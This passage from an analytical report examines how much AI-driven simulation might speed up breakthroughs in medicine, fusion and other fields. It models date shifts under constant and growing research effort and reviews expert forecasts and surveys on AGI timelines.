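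The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because Covid was spreading fast and made people ill within days, so the trials quickly showed whether the vaccines worked. Testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's means waiting for some untreated people to develop it. A highly effective drug could be tested in a smaller trial, but researchers would still have to wait for people in the comparison group to fall ill.

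Amodei's later statements keep roughly the same dates but mention fewer conditions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the warning that the physical world's response time may limit it. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports his September prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, which he made after Anthropic's Claude found what may be a new gene-editing mechanism. If the mechanism proves useful, it will be an example of the kind of discovery his forecast relies on.

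*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a November sales video, Amodei told potential Anthropic investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Amodei's 2024 essay had already given a similar timeframe, late 2031 to late 2036, under an aggressive AI timeline. But EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out that the essay made the timing conditional on powerful AI arriving and set different goals for each disease. The essay predicted only better treatment for heart disease, and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. It is a better guide to his reasoning than the sales video, which is a poor reason to think those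 limits have gone away.

### A catheter and an Alzheimer's drug

Bacteria can swim upstream through a urinary catheter into the body and cause infections. Anandkumar describes how researchers used a neural operator to simulate the bacteria in the flow and find an internal shape that blocks them. The new shape reduced contamination about 100-fold, and the team needed only one set of physical experiments to confirm it. Simulation replaced nearly all the usual trial and error in this case, but it could replace little of the physical testing needed for a drug to prevent Alzheimer's.

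| Condition | Catheter shape | Drug to prevent Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Known equations | good ones for the flow, and a workable model of the bacteria | none that link a molecule to memory loss |
| Cheap validation | one set of laboratory experiments | a large trial in people |
| Tolerance for error | high | low |
| Length of the process | probably hours or days | years |

Known equations let a simulation predict how a design will behave before anyone builds it. More capable AI may discover some of the missing equations, which could be its most valuable contribution in biology, but it will probably need new measurements to do so. Even good equations don't always remove the need for physical tests, since most new chips still fail in their first version.

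*Cheap validation* can partly make up for missing equations, because researchers can find and correct a model's mistakes quickly. It also affects how soon they can safely stop testing. To be 95% confident that a model is right at least 95% of the time, a team needs 59 correct predictions in a row. A laboratory could check 59 catheter shapes in weeks, but checking 59 predictions about Alzheimer's prevention would take 59 large trials.

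*Tolerance for error* depends on the size of the effect. If the simulation had exaggerated the catheter's benefit fivefold, the real catheter would still have cut contamination by a factor of 20. But if a drug is predicted to slow decline by a quarter, a small error in the prediction could hide that the drug does nothing or causes harm.

The *length of the process* matters mainly in combination with the other three. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know the equations and have checked them against many past eclipses. Without good equations, slow processes are the ones researchers would most like to simulate, and their simulations are the hardest to validate. Researchers can shorten the wait by finding an early sign of the outcome, such as a blood protein that predicts a disease. But they still need at least one long study to show that the protein predicts the disease,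 and a new type of drug might change the protein level without preventing the disease.

The catheter would also face some of these obstacles later. In the experiments, fewer bacteria got through the tube, but hospitals would have to use the catheter in patients and count infections to find out how many it prevents.

### What evidence would move each side?

The most useful evidence would be predictions that researchers publish before an experiment, with every failure counted. The benchmark *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Good scores on unpublished results would support Yudkowsky and Soares, particularly if the experiments were unlike earlier ones. If models became much better at mathematics and programming but these scores hardly improved, that would support Duraisamy and Dsouza.

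SPARC is a harder test because no tokamak has yet run under the conditions it is meant to reach. If Commonwealth Fusion Systems published detailed predictions first and SPARC's early high-power pulses matched them, sceptics should expect fewer test machines to be needed before a power station. A mismatch would suggest that designers still have to learn some things by running each new kind of fusion machine.

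In medicine, sceptics should change their minds if AI-designed drugs pass Phase 2 far more often than the current one in three, or if regulators accept simulated patients in place of some real ones and the drugs approved this way prove as safe as others. Optimists should change theirs if the pass rate stays about the same through several generations of much more capable AI, since that would mean better reasoning was not making up for missing knowledge of the human body.

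The total number of experiments would be a misleading measure for either side of this question. If AI halves the experiments needed for each new material but laboratories search for four times as many materials, they will run twice as many experiments as before. A better measure would be the number of experiments per success, compared across projects of similar difficulty.

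## How far does a faster rate of progress move the expected date?

In Benjamin Jones's example, making simulation 100 times as productive makes a field progress 1.38 times as fast. If the field's next breakthrough was 20 years away, that speed-up could bring it forward by about one to five and a half years, depending mainly on when the speed-up starts and whether the field's effort was already growing.

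### If effort stays constant

Suppose a field puts in the same effort every year and expects a breakthrough in T years. In year t₀ it becomes s times as fast. It has then done t₀ years' worth of the work, and the remaining T − t₀ years' worth takes 1/s as long as before, so

arrival year = t₀ + (T − t₀) ÷ s

If a breakthrough would otherwise take 20 years (T = 20) and progress becomes 1.38 times as fast (s = 1.38) from year 2 (t₀ = 2), the last 18 years of work take about 13. The breakthrough then arrives around year 15, about five years early. If the speed-up started in year 10 instead, the breakthrough would arrive just after year 17, less than three years early.

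For large speed-ups, the starting date matters more than the size of the speed-up. A tenfold speed-up starting in year 2 brings the breakthrough in year 3.8, and a hundredfold one brings it in year 2.2. But starting the tenfold speed-up five years later delays the breakthrough by four and a half years.

Forecasters often do this division without allowing for a delayed start. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes technologies that people could surely develop within 500 years, such as self-replicating space probes, and estimates that a superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could develop them in about five. The estimate holds only if every step becomes 100 times faster, including building and testing the probes.

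### If effort is already growing

Most successful fields attract more money and people over time. Suppose a field's effort grows continuously at a rate g, and it becomes s times as productive today. Growth alone would have made it that fast in ln(s)/g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The speed-up therefore puts the field's pace ln(s)/g years ahead of schedule. The field still has to do the work it would have done in the years it skipped, so the breakthrough moves by somewhat less:

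date shift < ln(s) ÷ g

With s at 1.38, the limit is 6.4 years if effort grows by 5% a year and 1.1 years if it grows by 30%. To get the exact date, add up the effort needed for the breakthrough under the old plan, and find when the faster field will have done the same amount of work. This gives

arrival year = ln(1 + (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ s) ÷ g

The table uses this formula for a speed-up of 1.38 that starts immediately.

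| Growth in effort | Shift if the breakthrough was 20 years away | Shift if it was 50 years away | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 years | 13.8 years | none |
| 5% a year | 3.8 years | 5.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 10% a year | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% a year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

In a growing field, most of the work towards a distant breakthrough happens in the last few years, when effort is greatest. A one-off speed-up therefore brings the breakthrough forward by only a small part of that period, however distant the breakthrough is.

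The limit can apply even when progress looks steady, because some fields, such as chip design, need growing effort just to keep their pace. AI itself is an extreme case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in methods, at about tenfold a year. If effective compute determines when AI reaches a given ability, multiplying it by 1.38 would bring the date forward by about seven weeks, and multiplying it by 100 would bring it forward by only two years. A lasting increase in the growth rate would move the date much more. If effective compute grew three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about a thousandfold a year, an ability six years away would arrive in two.

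The AI weather model FourCastNet runs 45,000 times faster than a conventional simulation. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that computers whose speed doubled every 18 months would not have provided such a gain until 2045, because it takes about fifteen and a half doublings, or 23 years. Being able to run a forecast that quickly 23 years sooner does not mean that forecast accuracy has advanced by 23 years.

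The paper's other two examples depend more on how the old trend would have continued. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. Generous and colleagues estimate that at that pace, biologists would not have matched AlphaFold until the 2070s. They also estimate that finding nearly 400,000 new stable materials at the old rate of 2,500 a year would have taken more than a century. Both estimates assume a constant pace, so they overstate the shift if effort or computing power would have grown anyway. Both also concern only one early step of research.

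### A programme with several stages

Applying a single speed-up to a whole field can make the expected date too early, because some steps don't get faster. A hypothetical programme for a new kind of power station might need four years of design, five of building, three of testing and three of licensing. If simulation makes design ten times faster and the other stages take as long as before, design takes 0.4 years and the programme takes 11.4 years instead of 15. Even instant design would save only four years. Applying the tenfold speed-up to the whole programme would wrongly predict that it takes 1.5 years.

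The savings add up if engineers have to build several machines one after another, each using the results of the last. Suppose they have to build two test machines and then a power station, and only the power station needs the three-year licensing stage. The test machines take 12 years each and the power station takes 15.

| Change | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 years | none |
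| Design ten times faster for all three | 28.2 years | 10.8 years |
| Second test machine unnecessary | 27 years | 12 years |
| Both | 19.8 years | 19.2 years |

Removing the need for one test machine saves slightly more time than speeding up the design of all three, but it requires a simulation that is more accurate as well as faster.

Faster design saves only 7.2 years if the first test machine is already under construction, because it can then help with just the other two. This is the case for SPARC, most of which has been built. The saving is also smaller if engineers would have designed the next machine while building the current one, because some of the design work would not have added to the total time.

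Adding people can't remove these sequences. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its output in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulator could shorten the sequence by letting them test many improvements at once.

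Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* for a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are biological processes that nobody can speed up. Doubling the speed of everything else cuts the project to 19.5 months. If AI makes the mental work 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the fixed three months make up 83% of it.

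Those higher speeds come from the best results on particular tasks, and eight senior biomedical researchers doubted that they would apply widely. All seven who judged the figure for experiment design thought it was too high, and seven of eight thought the same about the figure for carrying out experiments. The calculation also deliberately leaves out replacing experiments with simulation. If a reliable simulation replaced the three-month experiment, the project would take less than a month at the highest speeds, so this omission matters most when everything else is fast.

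*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same idea to Dario Amodei's forecast for biology. If 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes it instant, the remaining 10%, a sequence of new insights, limits the speed-up to tenfold. A century of progress would then take at least ten years. The paper treats this as matching Amodei's five to ten years, but at that speed, five years would bring at most half a century of progress. The 90% is also an assumption, so the match is weak evidence for the forecast.

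### Counting the same improvement twice

Many forecasts extend a past trend. A forecaster might see that batteries have improved steadily for 30 years and continue the line until it reaches the battery an electric airliner would need. Engineers also got better solvers and faster computers every few years during that period, so the trend already includes the benefits of improving simulation. Moving the forecast date earlier by the full effect of AI simulation would count some of those benefits twice.

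Suppose the trend already assumes that ordinary improvements in simulation will make the field 1.2 times as fast from year 2, and AI makes it 1.38 times as fast instead. Relative to the trend, the field is then 1.38 ÷ 1.2, or 1.15, times as fast. A breakthrough that the trend puts in year 20 arrives in year 17.7, which is 2.3 years earlier and less than half of the five-year shift in the first example.

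AI surrogates could even add nothing to a field's usual rate of progress. If ordinary computers are improving more slowly than they used to, the field may need surrogates just to stay on its old trend. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster and adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes a similar argument made by economists. Electricity, television and computers all changed daily life, but growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year. On this view, new technologies keep growth from slowing down, and AI will do the same.

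Cotra herself expects AI to raise growth well above 2% a year. She points out that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and that the Industrial Revolution increased it greatly, so it need not stay at 2%. Both arguments may be right, but about different kinds of AI. Faster surrogates look like a continuation of past improvements in simulation, but AI that could do all research and physical work would have no precedent in the trend.

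Adjusting developers' own dates for AI carries a similar risk. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's plasma simulator will help Commonwealth Fusion Systems search for good ways to run SPARC. The company knows about these tools when it gives a date for its first power station, so a forecaster who took several more years off that date for AI would probably be counting the tools' effect twice.

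### A small shift in a wide range

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

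If something brought every date in that forecast forward by three years, the chance of AGI by 2050 would rise from 50% to about 55%, assuming the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. AGI arriving in 2045 or 2055 would then be almost no evidence of whether the three-year shift was real.

A shift in the expected date can be much easier to estimate than the date itself. An engineer may be unsure whether a fusion plant will take 15 years or 40, but confident that a better model will save one six-month round of tests. To estimate the effect of AI-driven simulation, a forecaster should therefore compare two forecasts, one with it and one without, that make the same assumptions about everything else.

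A speed-up can also move the late end of a range by more years than the early end. If effort is constant and progress becomes 1.38 times as fast from year 2, a range of 10 to 40 years becomes about 8 to 30, so the early end moves by about two years and the late end by more than ten.

Changes in published forecasts are a poor guide to what simulation has done, because they are large enough to hide any effect of better simulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI in one series of researcher surveys moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey. According to AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116.

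### Estimates for particular technologies

Cotra expects much faster change than simulation alone could bring. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks that within another year or two it could control enough machinery to run the factories that make its own chips, though she is very uncertain how hard that will be. She has also written that a year or two after superhuman AI begins inventing, it will probably produce "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology", the last of which would build objects with atomic precision.

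JS Denain and Anson Ho examine that claim in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay that gives their own views. They split the argument into two parts. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which they find plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build almost anything within a couple of years. They think forecasters have neglected this second part, and that the time needed depends on how hard each technology is to develop.

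One proposed method of estimating the date has three steps. First, the forecaster picks a technology and defines it concretely, for example a probe that can land near another star, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onwards. Next, the forecaster states assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. Finally, the forecaster estimates how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

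Applying the third step to this report's question would require a list of stages like the one for the invented power station. If people working at today's pace would need 50 years to develop molecular nanotechnology, AI would have to speed up the work 25-fold to finish in two years, and no single chain of building, waiting and testing could take longer than that. Cotra may be right that AI-run factories and good simulations could meet both conditions, but we can't tell from a forecast of how clever AI will be.

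Denain and Ho also warn against inferring dates from economic growth, because even in an economy 100 times larger, people might not have worked out how to upload a brain. A forecaster relying on growth might conclude that if AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, a century of technology would arrive in a decade. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that progress would reach that pace once AI can replace human researchers.

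The main precedent for Denain and Ho's method is *exploratory engineering*, which uses known physics to work out whether a future machine is possible. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples, and that this kind of work is better at showing that a technology is possible than at predicting when it will arrive. Tsiolkovsky's equation was right, but he could not have used it to predict when the first such rocket would fly.

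Denain and Ho suggest that forecasters start with a billion AIs that only match top human experts, in answer to the likely objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do. If those AIs could build a technology within a few years, much smarter ones could too. But if they couldn't, a smarter AI might still find a shorter route. This kind of estimate can therefore support a fast forecast more firmly than it can rule one out, though a negative result would still show which steps the smarter AI has to avoid.

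### Faster production

Denain and Ho could think of only one public example, work by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, on how quickly robots could expand solar power. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies a similar approach to the whole economy. He assumes that AI and robots can do all production work, but that nobody invents anything else. Using US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other, he calculates that such an economy could double its output roughly every year.

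It could not start at that pace. Today's economy has few suitable robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. He thinks slow adoption might delay this growth by a few years, but calls the delay "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

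Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure by a rougher method. In the first stage it describes, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold. Robot factories then build more robot factories, doubling their number about once a year at first. In the last stage, which depends on a technology that nobody has invented, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note.

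These are mainly estimates of how fast an economy can make more of what it already knows how to make. They are of little use for predicting when the first fusion power station will work, because extra factories don't help while engineers wait for results from the previous machine.

More production can still bring inventions forward by supplying equipment for experiments. Forethought suggests that progress in some technologies may not speed up until there is more of this equipment, even if AI has become much better at research. That delay makes t₀ later in the first formula. If AI could make a field progress ten times as fast but the laboratories took five more years to build, a breakthrough due in year 20 would arrive in year 8.3 instead of 3.8. For physical technologies, the several years Binder allows for the first doubling could therefore matter more than how fast the economy grows afterwards.

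### Surveys that try to separate the effect of AI

A few surveys cover the effects of AI-assisted research specifically. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who are forecasters with very good records in competitions. The participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

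If this happened and growth then returned to its old pace, later AI milestones would arrive about four years earlier. But faster spending on chips could also cause the temporary increase in growth, so the basic question doesn't isolate AI's contribution to research. A second version comes closer by having the forecasters assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%.

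METR treats these results as only suggestive, since the groups were small and some individual answers differed by orders of magnitude. The results are also old by AI standards. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites them alongside a much bolder forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026, he gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

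In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and to 95 if it progresses rapidly. The survey gives levels instead of dates, but if life expectancy rose evenly to 95, it would reach 85 in roughly 2052, nearly 50 years sooner than with slow progress. The shift is so large because life expectancy rises so gradually in the slow case that even a modest gain takes decades.

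This includes everything AI might do for health, from discovering drugs to making people richer. None of these surveys separates the effect of simulation from AI's other effects. A survey could do so by asking engineers when they expect a particular breakthrough, such as a fusion plant that supplies electricity for a year, in two futures where AI improves equally. In one of them, engineers would have to keep using the simulation tools of 2026. The difference between each engineer's two dates would estimate the date shift from better simulation.
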